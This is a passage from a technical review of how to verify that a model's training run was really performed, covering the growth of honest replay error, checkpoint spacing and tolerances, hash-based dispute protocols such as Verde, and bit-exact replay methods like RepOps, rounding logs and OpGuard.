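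With one-step segments, the differences in honest runs were very consistent. Su and colleagues set the limits using the first 100 steps and tested them on the next 3,000. In each of seven set-ups, no more than 0.43% of honest steps exceeded either limit, even without a safety margin. The differences were largest early in training, when the loss was high, so limits set on early steps are looser than necessary later on.

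They were also much smaller than the effects of cheating. The researchers tripled the limits for later tests. When the trainer left out a tenth of a batch, the gradient differences for Qwen3-4B averaged about 39,000 times the tripled limits. An undeclared switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic produced differences about 9,500 times the limits.

Limits calibrated on one set-up mostly worked on others. Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on some verifier GPUs and then replayed 1,000 honest one-step segments on others, and none of the nine combinations produced a false rejection. Changing the training data mattered more than changing the GPU. Limits set while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from training on general instructions, but limits set on the instructions rejected none of the mathematics segments.

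### How honest differences change with the stride

For longer strides, Su and colleagues mostly report how often honest segments exceed the limits, and give much less detail on the size of the differences. They report no false rejections in tests with strides of up to 4,000 steps. But they recalibrated the limits for each stride, so this result shows that the differences over long segments were predictable, not that they were small.

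Their comparison with proof-of-learning gives indirect evidence of how large these distances are. They simulated a trainer who adds a push towards a chosen wrong answer to each gradient, making it as strong as the check allows. One check limited the Euclidean distance between the replayed and recorded weights to the largest distance between honest replays. Under this limit, the attack on Qwen3-4B never succeeded with one-step segments. It succeeded 13% of the time at 100 steps, 31% at 400 and every time at 2,000, so the limit evidently became looser as the segments got longer. For BERT-large, the success rate rose from 2% to 11% at 400 steps and was still 11% at 2,000.

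This suggests that honest weight differences kept growing over hundreds of steps, at least in Qwen3-4B. But an attack either changes the answer or doesn't, so success rates are too coarse to separate steady accumulation from slow exponential growth.

The strength of the attacker's push also gives a rough idea of the one-step error in Qwen3-4B. The limit on weight distance let the attacker add about a ten-thousandth of the target gradient. If that gradient was about as long as the ordinary one, honest replays of one step differed by roughly a ten-thousandth of the step's movement. As a share of movement, the largest honest errors in Nguyen and colleagues' convolutional networks were 50 to 840 times as large, but they built up over 50 steps and in a different kind of network.

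Long segments also make the limits depend more on individual segments. Su and colleagues set the limits for Qwen3-4B on 80 segments of 200 steps, then removed one segment at a time. At the percentiles they checked, this changed the limit on absolute differences by up to 23% and the limit on relative differences by up to 55%. With 100 one-step segments, removing one changed the limit on absolute differences by less than 5%. One unusually noisy segment can therefore largely determine what counts as normal. The false rejections of convolutional networks in *SciCheck* came from the opposite problem, because the calibration happened to include no unusually noisy segment.

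Applying these results to pretraining would be risky. In many of the Qwen3-4B runs, only one matrix of about 25 million weights was trainable. The tests with different GPUs used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. Fine-tuning a small part of a trained network gives differences fewer directions to grow in than training the whole network from random weights does. However, in a test with about a billion trainable weights, the differences in honest replays stayed within the limits.

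### The same error on different scales

The published figures for reproduction error use several denominators, and a value of 1 means something different for each.

| Difference divided by | Used by | A value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | Chang and colleagues | The difference is as long as the weights themselves |
| Distance between independent networks | Jia and colleagues | The replay is no closer than an unrelated network |
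| Distance moved during the segment | Nguyen and colleagues | The error equals the segment's whole movement, as it does if the trainer skipped it |
| Largest honest gradient difference | Su and colleagues | The difference is at the edge of what honest runs produced |

The choice of scale matters most for short segments. The table assumes a network with ResNet-20's dimensions, in which independent runs end 1.29 weight lengths apart, and a 50-step segment that moves the weights by 1% of their length. It converts the largest honest error implied by the *SciCheck* tolerances, and the error of a skipped segment, to the other two scales for weights.

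| | Divided by the segment's movement | Divided by the weight length | Divided by $D_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replay | 0.084 | 0.00084 | 0.00065 |
| Segment the trainer never computed | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0078 |

Both errors look negligible next to $D_{\text{ref}}$. They would easily meet Jia and colleagues' requirement, and a tolerance of 0.1 on their scale would accept the skipped segment. An error far below the distance between independent networks shows that two models are related, which may be enough in an ownership dispute. But to show that the trainer carried out particular steps, the error has to be small compared with how far those steps move the weights.

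In Jia and colleagues' one-step result, an error of 0.001 on their scale is a distance of about 0.07. A single SGD step with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by 0.1. If the steps in their run were about that size, the largest error from an honest replay was nearly as large as a step, even though it appears in the table as 0.001. They do suggest one rule of thumb based on how far the weights move, which is to set the tolerance at the average size of a few gradient updates.

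The same caution applies to the language model that Chang and colleagues retrained. After 100 steps, copies of it were 0.02 weight lengths apart, about 1.4% of the final distance between runs with different seeds. The separation was probably a much larger share of the distance the weights had moved by then, because the copies had trained so briefly. Conversely, the 56% ratio for the group's repeat of Ai2's second fine-tuning stage looks poor mainly because runs of that stage with different seeds also ended close together.

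Dividing by movement also has a weakness, because the movement can become very small. Training usually ends with a low learning rate, which shrinks both the steps and the effect of gradient errors, but not the rounding error from storing each new weight. Storing a 32-bit weight can shift it by up to 6 parts in 100 million. If a late segment moves the weights by only one part in a million, a single rounding of that size is 6% of the movement. An honest trainer's error could therefore rise towards the end of training on this scale while it falls on the others. The *SciCheck* runs used a fixed learning rate setting, so they don't show how large this effect is.

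## What the growth implies for checkpoint spacing and tolerance

A trainer must choose the checkpoint interval before the run starts, and a verifier must choose a tolerance before judging the record. Both choices depend on how far honest runs separate between checkpoints. If the separation grows in proportion to the number of steps, it is only ten times as large after 1,000 steps as after 100. If it grows exponentially, the 1,000-step segment may be useless for checking.

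### Which growth law to plan with

The experiments used different networks and different units, but each gives some idea of how a separation changes over time.

| Experiment | How the separation changed |
|---|---|
| Small networks on iris and MNIST data, early in training | Exponent of 0.33 to 0.68 per step, for about 30 steps in the MNIST network |
| Iris networks after 4,000 steps, small transformer after 3,000 | Mostly flat, or an exponent of at most 0.0094 |
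| ResNet-20 after perturbations of 0.01% to 10% | No visible exponential growth, and similar curves for every size |
| Billion-weight language model, same-seed reruns | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ at step 1, 0.019 at step 100, about 1.22 at step 2,500, 1.34 at the end |
| ResNet-20, replayed segments | 0.001 of $D_{\text{ref}}$ after one step, below 0.57 after one epoch, 0.955 after the full run |
| Small convolutional networks, 50-step replays | Largest errors between 0.005 and 0.084 of the segment's movement |

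Neither exponential growth nor steady accumulation alone describes the billion-weight model that Chang and colleagues retrained. If its early exponential growth rate of about 0.09 per step had continued, the copies would have been 154 weight lengths apart by step 200. After step 2,500, the distance increased by 0.12 weight lengths, but it would have increased by 33 if it had kept rising at its average rate over the previous 2,400 steps.

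Fast growth followed by slow spreading describes this run much better, and the other results are compatible with it. Even the ResNet-20 runs could have started with a short burst of fast growth that isn't visible in the curves.

The ResNet-20 replay errors fit this growth rate less closely. At 0.09 per step, an error of 0.001 would pass 0.57 after about 45 steps, but Jia and colleagues found that the error was still below 0.57 after 390. Growth may have been slower in their network, or it may have been just as fast but levelled off at a lower value. Two replays of a segment cannot end further apart than the combined distance they travel, and one epoch moves the weights less than a whole run does.

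This account is an inference from separate experiments. None of them recorded a small separation at every step of a large run until it levelled off.

A verifier also needs to know why the spreading slows. In the billion-weight model, it slowed at least partly because the copies were already about as far apart as they could get. A replay starts from the recorded checkpoint with a separation near zero, so any fast growth can begin again. The slow drift between two reruns after step 60,000 therefore doesn't show how quickly a fresh replay from that step would diverge from the recorded run.

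A network that becomes less sensitive as it trains would help. The late measurements on the iris networks and the small transformer suggest that this happens, as do the lower loss barriers that Kwok and colleagues found when they perturbed ResNet-20 after 125 steps. Their results on fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks suggest otherwise, because a later perturbation led to nearly the same final distance as an early one.

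The convolutional networks of Nguyen and colleagues are another reason for caution. If the error after one step was a ten-thousandth of the segment's movement, it had to grow with an exponent of about 0.09 to reach 0.084 in 50 steps. If it was a millionth, the exponent was about 0.2. Fast growth can therefore occur later in training too, unless the noisiest segments all came from the start.

The safest plan is to assume exponential growth within each segment and to measure the exponent near the checkpoint in question. This wastes storage if the growth isn't exponential, but a trainer who wrongly assumes linear growth will save too few checkpoints for anyone to check the record, and can't go back to save the missing ones.

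### The longest usable segment

Setting the accumulated noise under exponential growth equal to the tolerance $\delta$ and solving for the number of steps gives

$$k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta\,(e^{\lambda}-1)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the new noise per step and $\lambda$ is the exponent. The formula assumes that all the noise points in the same direction. If $\lambda = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-2}$, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measured relative to the length of the weight vector, the longest usable segment is about 125 steps.

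Making the noise ten times smaller extends this only to about 171 steps. The separation grows tenfold every $\ln 10 / 0.05 \approx 46$ steps, so each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 46 steps. Moving every operation from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers would make the noise roughly a billion times smaller and allow about 540 steps.

Loosening the tolerance lengthens the segment just as slowly, so tightening it requires fairly few extra checkpoints. Cutting $\delta$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-3}$ shortens the segment from 125 steps to 79, so a check that is ten times stricter needs about 1.6 times as many checkpoints.

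The exponent matters far more than the precision. The table keeps the tolerance at $10^{-2}$.

| Growth | Longest segment, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | Longest segment, $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.68$ (MNIST network, early) | 14 | 17 |
| $\lambda = 0.09$ (billion-weight model, early) | 76 | 102 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 125 | 171 |
| $\lambda = 0.0094$ (small transformer, late) | 485 | 729 |
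| No amplification, aligned noise | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| No amplification, independent noise | 100 million | 10 billion |

Without amplification, aligned noise adds up linearly, so reducing it tenfold allows a segment ten times as long. If the noise is independent, the same reduction allows a segment a hundred times as long. But independence makes little difference once the separation grows exponentially. At $\lambda = 0.05$, independent noise extends the segment from 125 steps to about 162. If $\lambda$ is negative, the error levels off, and the segment can be any length provided the tolerance is above that level.

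The billion-weight model gives a rough check on these numbers. The exponent estimate of 0.09 ignored noise after the first step. If every step added aligned noise of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, an exponent of 0.062 would be enough to produce the distance between the copies at step 100, and that distance would have passed $10^{-2}$ at about step 90. This is only a little sooner than in the 125-step example, though the learning-rate warm-up makes both the noise and the exponent uncertain.

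A skipped segment could also pass under a tolerance of 1% of the weight vector's length. Setting the tolerance as a share of the segment's movement avoids this but shortens the segment further. Suppose each step moves the weights by $10^{-4}$ of their length and the error may be at most a tenth of the net movement. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the segment can be at most about 73 steps long if the weights move in a straight line, or about 25 if they move in a random walk.

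### What storage and replay cost

With Adam, a training state stored in 32-bit numbers takes about 12 bytes per weight: four for the weight and four for each of the two running averages. A checkpoint of a billion-weight model is therefore about 12 GB. Saving one every 125 steps of a 100,000-step run produces 800 checkpoints, or about 9.6 TB.

The verifier can replay a random sample of segments instead of the whole run, and Nguyen and colleagues work out how many it needs. If the trainer skipped the computation for 10% of the segments, each draw has at most a 90% chance of missing them, so the probability that $q$ draws all miss is at most $0.9^q$. This falls below 5% at $q = 29$. Replaying 29 segments of 125 steps takes 3,625 steps, or 3.6% of the run.

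The number 29 doesn't depend on how long the segments are, so shorter segments make replay cheaper and storage more expensive.

| Growth assumed | Segment length | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of steps to replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.09$ | 76 | 1,316 | 15.8 TB | 2.2% |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 125 | 800 | 9.6 TB | 3.6% |
| $\lambda = 0.05$, ten times less noise | 171 | 585 | 7.0 TB | 5.0% |
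| $\lambda = 0.0094$ | 485 | 207 | 2.5 TB | 14% |
| No amplification, aligned noise | 10,000 | 10 | 0.12 TB | 100% |

In the last row, the run has only ten segments, so one missing segment is 10% of it, and the verifier has to replay all ten to be 95% sure of finding the missing one. Very long segments would therefore be a poor choice even if training did not amplify numerical differences.

Very short segments slow verification, because the verifier has to load and authenticate a checkpoint for each one. Su and colleagues estimated the effect for a million-step fine-tuning run with 24.9 million trainable weights and five verifiers, each replaying 5% of the segments. Verification would take 337 hours with one-step segments, 7.7 hours with 100-step segments and 4.6 hours with 2,000-step segments. Storage would fall from 90.6 TiB with one-step segments to 46.5 GiB with 2,000-step segments.

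Replaying a fixed share of the run, as they do, doesn't guarantee a fixed chance of detection. At 2,000 steps per segment, 5% of the run is 25 segments, which gives about a 93% chance of catching a trainer who skipped a tenth of the run. At 100 steps per segment, it is 500 segments, and detection is practically certain.

Storing the weights in 16 bits, as Jia and colleagues do, can increase total storage. Rounding a weight vector to FP16 moves it by about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of its length. Only the verifier starts from the rounded weights, so the replay begins with an error 200 times the noise of a single step. At $\lambda = 0.05$, this shortens the longest segment from 125 steps to about 76. Each checkpoint shrinks from 12 GB to 10 GB, but the run needs 1,316 of them, so the total rises to 13 TB. The trainer could avoid this by also continuing from the rounded weights at each checkpoint,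 but that would slightly change the training.

Deleting checkpoints early saves much more storage. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer publishes a digital fingerprint of the checkpoints at the end of each epoch. The verifier then draws the segments to check, and the trainer deletes the checkpoints not needed for them. This cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their small networks. In the billion-weight example, the trainer could publish a fingerprint every 4,000 steps. It would then hold 32 checkpoints at a time (384 GB) plus the starting state and final weights of the 29 drawn segments (464 GB), less than 1 TB in all.

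The draws have to stay unpredictable until the end of the run. A trainer who knows that the verifier will check 29 segments in total can skip the rest of the run without being caught once all 29 have been drawn. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability instead, which would be 3.6% here.

A verifier also needs the training data to replay a segment. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the share of the dataset a verifier should expect to receive. For their 200-epoch image runs, checking one 12-step segment per epoch covers about 3% of the steps but requires 99.8% of the images, because the images are reshuffled every epoch. If a language model reads its text only once, checking 3.6% of the steps requires only 3.6% of the data.

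### Checking more segments rejects more honest runs

The tolerance also affects how many draws the verifier needs. The figure of 29 assumes that a segment the trainer never computed always fails the check. If a loose tolerance let half of such segments pass, the verifier would need 59 draws for the same 95%.

A tight tolerance has the opposite problem of rejecting honest runs, because a run fails if any one of its checked segments fails. Drawing 29 segments instead of ten would raise the share of honest convolutional runs that fail Nguyen and colleagues' replay check from about 3% to about 8%. At the 1.1% failure rate per segment that Su and colleagues measured after a change of dataset, 29 draws would reject 27% of honest runs. Su and colleagues assume a false rejection rate of only 0.5% for a whole task when they calculate the size of the trainer's deposit.

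To keep false rejections to 1% of runs, a verifier can tolerate failures in no more than about one honest segment in 2,900. Confirming such a low rate directly is impractical, because 95% confidence would require about 8,700 honest replays without a failure. At 125 steps each, those replays would take over a million steps, more than ten times the length of the run. Verifiers therefore measure a few segments and add a margin, such as Nguyen and colleagues' factor of ten.

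Whether a margin is large enough depends on the segment's length. The error after $k$ steps grows roughly as $e^{\lambda k}$, so a small change in the exponent $\lambda$ matters more when $k$ is large. Suppose the typical exponent is 0.05 but some segments have 0.07. After 125 steps, the error in those segments is nearly nine times the typical error, which uses up almost all of a tenfold margin. After 79 steps, it is only 3.5 times the typical error.

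The 125-step segment is too long in practice because the typical honest error equals the tolerance by the last step, leaving no margin. A tenfold margin shortens the segment to 79 steps and raises storage to about 15 TB.

Su and colleagues choose the segment length by testing rather than from a formula. They use the longest length at which false rejections stay below a set rate and the strongest tampering that fits within the limits has an acceptably small effect. This method doesn't depend on any growth law, but someone has to repeat the tests for each new kind of training.

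### Why one tolerance fits badly

The error from honest computation varies during a run. In Su and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, limits loose enough for the noisy early steps were looser than the later steps needed.

A falling learning rate makes this worse. Suppose a verifier sets the tolerance to a tenth of a segment's movement at the peak learning rate. If the rate later falls to a tenth of its peak, and the movement falls in proportion, the tolerance equals the entire movement, and a trainer could skip the segment and still pass.

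Errors also vary by layer. After the first step of the billion-weight reruns, a few normalization layers still matched exactly while almost everything else differed. A single distance over all the weights combines the layers, so a large error in one layer can fit within the tolerance meant for all of them. If a network has 100 weight tensors with equal honest errors, the overall error is ten times that of any one tensor. With a tenfold margin, an overall tolerance lets a single tensor be off by nearly 100 times its honest error, while a separate tolerance for each tensor would limit it to ten times.

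| Tolerance | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole run | In Su and colleagues' one-step tests, limits from the first 100 steps held for at least 99.5% of the next 3,000 | Too loose late in training |
| Varies with the phase of training | Honest differences shrink after the early steps, and sensitivity changes with the phase | No direct comparison with a fixed tolerance |
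| Separate for each layer | Honest errors differ between layers after one step | Many more comparisons, each of which can fail |
| Set by replaying the same segment several times | Repeats of fine-tuning ended about as far from the published result as from each other | Multiplies the cost of replay |

**A fixed tolerance** is the simplest option, and the early-calibration results show that it can work for fine-tuning. It is riskier for pretraining, where the noise may change much more over the run. A generous tolerance does not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues point to earlier work in which forged records passed replay checks whose tolerance was set to allow for the worst honest segments.

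Dividing the error by the segment's movement removes part of the problem, because the tolerance then shrinks with the learning rate. But it doesn't account for changes in the exponent.

**A phase-dependent tolerance** would be calibrated on separate segments from each phase of training, such as the warm-up, peak and decline of the learning rate. The checkpoint interval can also vary by phase. If the exponent were 0.09 for the first 2,500 steps and 0.0094 afterwards, the trainer could save every 76 steps at first and every 485 steps later. This would produce about 235 checkpoints totalling 2.8 TB, compared with 15.8 TB for saving every 76 steps throughout. The verifier should then draw segments with probability proportional to their length, since a longer segment contains more of the training.

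This saving depends on an exponent from a very small transformer late in its training, and the exponent for a large model would need to be measured. The phases also have to follow what happens in the run, because a new dataset or a second warm-up could make the network sensitive again.

**Per-layer tolerances** have the least evidence. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two matrices in the last layer of Qwen3-4B in separate runs. Honest steps exceeded the limit on relative differences 1 time in 3,000 for the feed-forward matrix and 7 times in 3,000 for the attention matrix. But each matrix had its own limit, so these results don't show how a shared limit would have performed.

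Another of their tests suggests that layers don't always need separate limits. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to existing layers, and varied which layers received them. Limits from one range of layers rejected at most 0.1% of honest segments from another. But the ranges all overlapped, so this was an easy test.

Separate tolerances also create more chances for a false rejection. Checking 99 tensors in each of 29 segments means 2,871 comparisons. If their errors were independent, keeping false rejections to 1% of runs would allow only about one comparison in 290,000 to fail. Errors in neighbouring layers are probably correlated, which would relax this requirement by an unknown amount.

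The percentile limits that Su and colleagues use are a compromise. A Euclidean distance reduces all the differences to one number, so a large error in a few places can give the same distance as a small error everywhere. Their 23 percentiles keep most of the distribution's shape and can tell these two cases apart. They are also quick to estimate. Using a random sample of 200,000 of the 24.9 million gradient entries took 0.035 seconds per step instead of 7.3, and each percentile was off by less than half a percentage point in rank. However, the percentiles don't identify the layer where the errors occur.

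### Calibrating from repeated honest replays

Measuring honest noise can take far longer than checking the trainer's segments. Nguyen and colleagues replay ten segments in less than 1.5 seconds, but their full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the network again. Most of that time goes to a complete training run by the verifier, which also supplies the honest segments for calibration. This is practical for networks with half a million weights, but it defeats the purpose for a large language model, where the verifier is trying to avoid repeating the run.

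Su and colleagues instead calibrate on the early part of a run, and say that five segments may be enough. Their own stability tests suggest that five may be too few when the segments are long. With ten segments of 200 steps, leaving one out changed the limit on relative differences by up to 83%, compared with 55% for 80 segments. This sensitivity is expected if the error depends exponentially on conditions within each segment, because one unusual segment can then be many times noisier than the rest.

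A verifier can avoid relying on other segments by replaying each drawn segment several times. If the trainer was honest, the recorded result is in effect one more replay, and it should differ from the other replays about as much as they differ from one another. A tolerance based on the differences between replays adapts to the phase, the learning rate and the data without any model of how they affect the noise. The repeat of OLMo 2's second fine-tuning stage passed a comparison of this kind. In the 125-step example, replaying each of 29 segments three times would take about 11% as many steps as the full training run.

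This method needs a margin too. With three replays and one honest record, the record will be the most distant of the four about a quarter of the time by chance. And if all the replays use one type of GPU while the trainer used another, the replays may be closer to each other than to an honest record. Su and colleagues deal with this by calibrating across several types of GPU.

Repeated replays also give the two numbers that the segment formula needs. The verifier can record the distance between two replays after every step. The first distance estimates the noise $\varepsilon$, and the slope of the distance's logarithm estimates $\lambda$ once the growth is steady. A trainer could do the same during the run and adjust the checkpoint interval to match. Duplicating 200 of every 5,000 steps would add 4% to the computation, and the trainer could then use an exponent measured in the run itself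 instead of one from another network.

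## Replay that requires exact agreement

When the separation between two runs grows exponentially, reducing the rounding noise lengthens the longest usable segment only slightly. Removing the noise completely keeps the separation at zero, whatever the growth rate. A verifier whose replay matches the trainer's run bit for bit therefore needs neither a tolerance nor an estimate of the growth rate.

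The agreement does have to be complete. One differing bit is enough for the runs to start separating as before.

### Comparing hashes instead of weights

Exact replay lets two parties compare checkpoints without sending them to each other. Each party computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint of its checkpoint, and they compare the hashes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so hashes can't show whether two checkpoints match within a tolerance.

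Once two runs differ, their later checkpoint hashes almost always differ too, so the first mismatch shows which segment of training went wrong. With 1,024 checkpoints, the parties can find that segment in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. In principle, rounding could erase a difference and make some later hashes match again. The search would still end at a segment where the hashes match at the start but not at the end, because the runs agree at the beginning and disagree at the end.

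Srivastava and colleagues arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. Each leaf is the hash of one checkpoint, and each node above is the hash of its children, so the top hash depends on every checkpoint in the run. An auditor repeats the training and first compares the top hash with the trainer's. If they differ, the auditor and trainer follow the differing branches down to the first checkpoint where their hashes differ. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

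### How Verde narrows a dispute to one step

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply the same idea to a client who pays two or more companies to run the same training job. If the results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client, works out who is wrong. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and each trainer saved 100 checkpoints:

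1. Both trainers send the hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first mismatch, which narrows the dispute to 1,000 steps.
2. Both trainers replay those steps from the last matching checkpoint and hash their state every ten steps. The referee again finds the first mismatch.
3. They replay the remaining ten steps and hash every one. This leaves a single step with an agreed start and two different results.
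4. Within that step, each trainer hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. If the trainers disagree about the operation itself or its inputs, the referee can settle the matter from the agreed model description and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee computes that one operation.

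Each trainer replays 1,010 steps, or 1% of the run. With $N$ checkpoints at each level, the share is

$$\frac1N + \frac1{N^2} + \frac1{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints of an eight-billion-weight model take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes. They count only the weights, at 32 bits each. Saving Adam's running averages as well would triple the storage, to about 9.6 TB for 100 checkpoints.

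The guarantee depends on at least one trainer being honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and there is no dispute. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. The client also pays for the training at least twice.

### Spacing checkpoints by cost

With exact replay, saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but increases recomputation. The table uses the example from the previous section, a billion-weight model with 12 GB checkpoints and a 100,000-step run.

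| Checkpoints kept | Steps between them | Storage | Share each trainer replays in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.24 TB | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.2 TB | 1.0% |
| 800 | 125 | 9.6 TB | 0.13% |

With a tolerance of 1% of the weight length, an exponent of 0.05 and noise of $10^{-6}$ per step, only the last row would have been usable.

Hashing takes time too. Arun and colleagues took about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and Adam averages of a billion-weight model on an Apple M3 computer. The language model reruns by Chang and colleagues took about five seconds per step, so hashing after every step could make such a run about 50% longer, unless the hashing ran alongside the training. With one hash every 125 steps, the added time is negligible.

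Exact replay also helps when a verifier checks one trainer by sampling segments, because the trainer can hash its state more often than it saves it. Suppose the trainer hashes every 125 steps but saves a checkpoint every 1,000. When the verifier draws a 125-step segment, the trainer recreates its starting state by replaying from the last saved checkpoint, and the verifier checks that state against the hash recorded during the run. Saving every 1,000 steps instead of every 125 cuts storage from 9.6 TB to 1.2 TB. For 29 segments, the verifier still replays only 3.6% of the run, while the trainer has to replay about 13% to recreate the starting states. This would not work with noisy replay, because the recreated states would differ from the originals.

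### Fixing the order of additions

Exact replay requires honest parties to get the same bits on their own hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. Each value in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps lets different cores compute different values at the same time, but adds the products for each value one after another in a fixed order.

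Giving up some parallel work makes training slower. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than PyTorch's usual operations on two types of NVIDIA GPU.

| Model | Extra time on a T4 | Extra time on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 374% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA | Not tested | 126% |

The slowdown is smaller for large matrices because they still leave enough parallel work to keep the GPU busy. Arun and colleagues attribute the slow billion-weight result on the T4 to its smaller memory and lower bandwidth.

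These figures probably understate the slowdown for a large language model, because both sides of the comparison used 32-bit arithmetic and such models usually train with faster 16-bit multiplications. Arun and colleagues argue that a fixed order of operations would work in any number format, but RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers because fewer GPUs follow a common standard for 16-bit ones. RepOps also works only when each party trains on a single GPU.

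### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add in its own order, then round away the differences. Both parties compute each layer in 64-bit numbers and round the output to 32 bits. The rounded outputs match unless the two 64-bit results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the halfway point between two adjacent 32-bit numbers.

If the trainer gets 2.4999999 and the auditor gets 2.5000001, rounding to whole numbers gives the trainer 2 and the auditor 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "down" in a log, and the auditor follows the log and also rounds down to 2.

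The auditor can't copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 3.0000001 and the auditor gets 2.9999999, both would normally round to 3. But the trainer rounded down, so an auditor who copied that direction would get 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only for results near a halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained the image network ResNet-50 from random weights for 100 epochs and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. When the auditor used the log, the resulting weights matched the trainer's in every bit.

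| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed log per training step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor changed per step | About 25 | About 21 |

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Almost all of the log was unnecessary. In ResNet-50, the auditor needed about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries per step, but nobody can yet predict which entries it will need.

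Rounding more coarsely leaves fewer halfway points for two results to straddle. When the researchers dropped five or six more bits, the auditor needed no corrections in the steps they measured, and accuracy did not change. A long run would still need the log, because a ResNet-50 run of this length has about 78,000 steps and a single missed correction would make every later hash differ.

The log takes less than 1/140 of the storage needed to save GPT-2's training state after every step. Saving a checkpoint every 140 steps would take about as much space as the log.

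Large batches are a bigger problem because the log grows with the amount of data each step processes. The GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens per step. At the 1.4 million tokens per step that Chang and colleagues used, the log for even this small model would reach about 55 GB per step, or nearly 4 petabytes over their whole run.

The method also gives the trainer some influence over the auditor's result. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could try both rounding directions wherever the auditor's value is near a halfway point, then pick the final model they prefer. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary behaviour, because every candidate still follows the agreed data and settings. They leave open what a trainer could achieve by choosing among the candidates. Arun and colleagues separately object that nothing guarantees the GPUs' disagreements stay within the extra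 digits.

### Exact comparison in production

Experience at ByteDance suggests that exact agreement is practical for large training runs, at least on that company's machines. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system that ByteDance engineers use to compare a suspect run with a reference run. The system computes a fingerprint of each major operation's inputs and outputs and reports the first operation whose fingerprint differs between the runs.

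In one case, a run on about a thousand GPUs triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause. The error was a race condition, in which the result depends on which core finishes first. It occurred in the backward pass of the operation that looks up each token's vector, and it changed a few rows of the gradient when the batch contained certain rare combinations of tokens.

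The suspect run and the reference run had exactly the same loss at step 3,080, but their losses differed by about $10^{-5}$ at step 3,081. The race had occurred in the backward pass of step 3,080, after the program had computed that step's loss, so it first affected the loss at step 3,081. With OpGuard, finding the faulty operation took about 15 minutes.

This small difference was strong evidence of a fault because the runs had agreed exactly for thousands of steps. It would not be meaningful between noisy runs like Chang and colleagues' honest copies, whose losses differed visibly within 26 steps.

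Zhou and colleagues got runs to match bit for bit more often than they had expected. They report exact matches between software versions several commits (saved code changes) apart, between runs with and without certain memory-saving features, and between different training frameworks, as long as both runs performed the same model computation.

Their list of 20 production bugs doesn't show that two different frameworks stay identical for a whole segment. Four of the bugs came from comparing frameworks whose code differed by more than 10,000 lines, and in all four the first mismatch appeared in the first step. The long stretches of agreement, up to 4,955 steps, came from comparing a program with itself, so the list supports the claim more strongly for repeats of the same program.

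The engineers first had to remove a lot of variation by fixing the random seeds and data order, choosing deterministic kernels, and making the GPUs combine their partial sums in the same order. When they applied OpGuard to a new model, they typically still found two to ten harmless differences, for example in unused padding or temporary memory. A verifier can avoid most of these by hashing only the state that affects later training steps.

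The remaining noise came from kernels whose results depended on timing. By design, OpGuard leaves this noise visible and treats it as a bug. An honest trainer may not know about such a race condition, since the one in the token lookup had been in PyTorch for seven years, so a verifier can't be as strict.

OpGuard's fingerprint is also unsuitable for detecting cheating because it ignores the order of the bytes, so swapping two rows of weights leaves it unchanged. It is quick to compute and works well for accidental errors, but a verifier needs a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

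### What exactness costs, and on which hardware

Determinism may slow training very little when both runs use the same hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a step-time difference of less than 0.01% between deterministic and ordinary training at ByteDance. Some earlier tests had large slowdowns, such as 85% for one image network, which shows that the effect depends on the operations used and the quality of their deterministic versions.

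Exact replay is harder on different hardware. According to Zhou and colleagues, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library gives repeatable results only with the same software version, GPU architecture and number of processing units. A verifier without the trainer's type of GPU would need something like RepOps or a rounding log. The papers describing these two methods leave training across several GPUs to future work.

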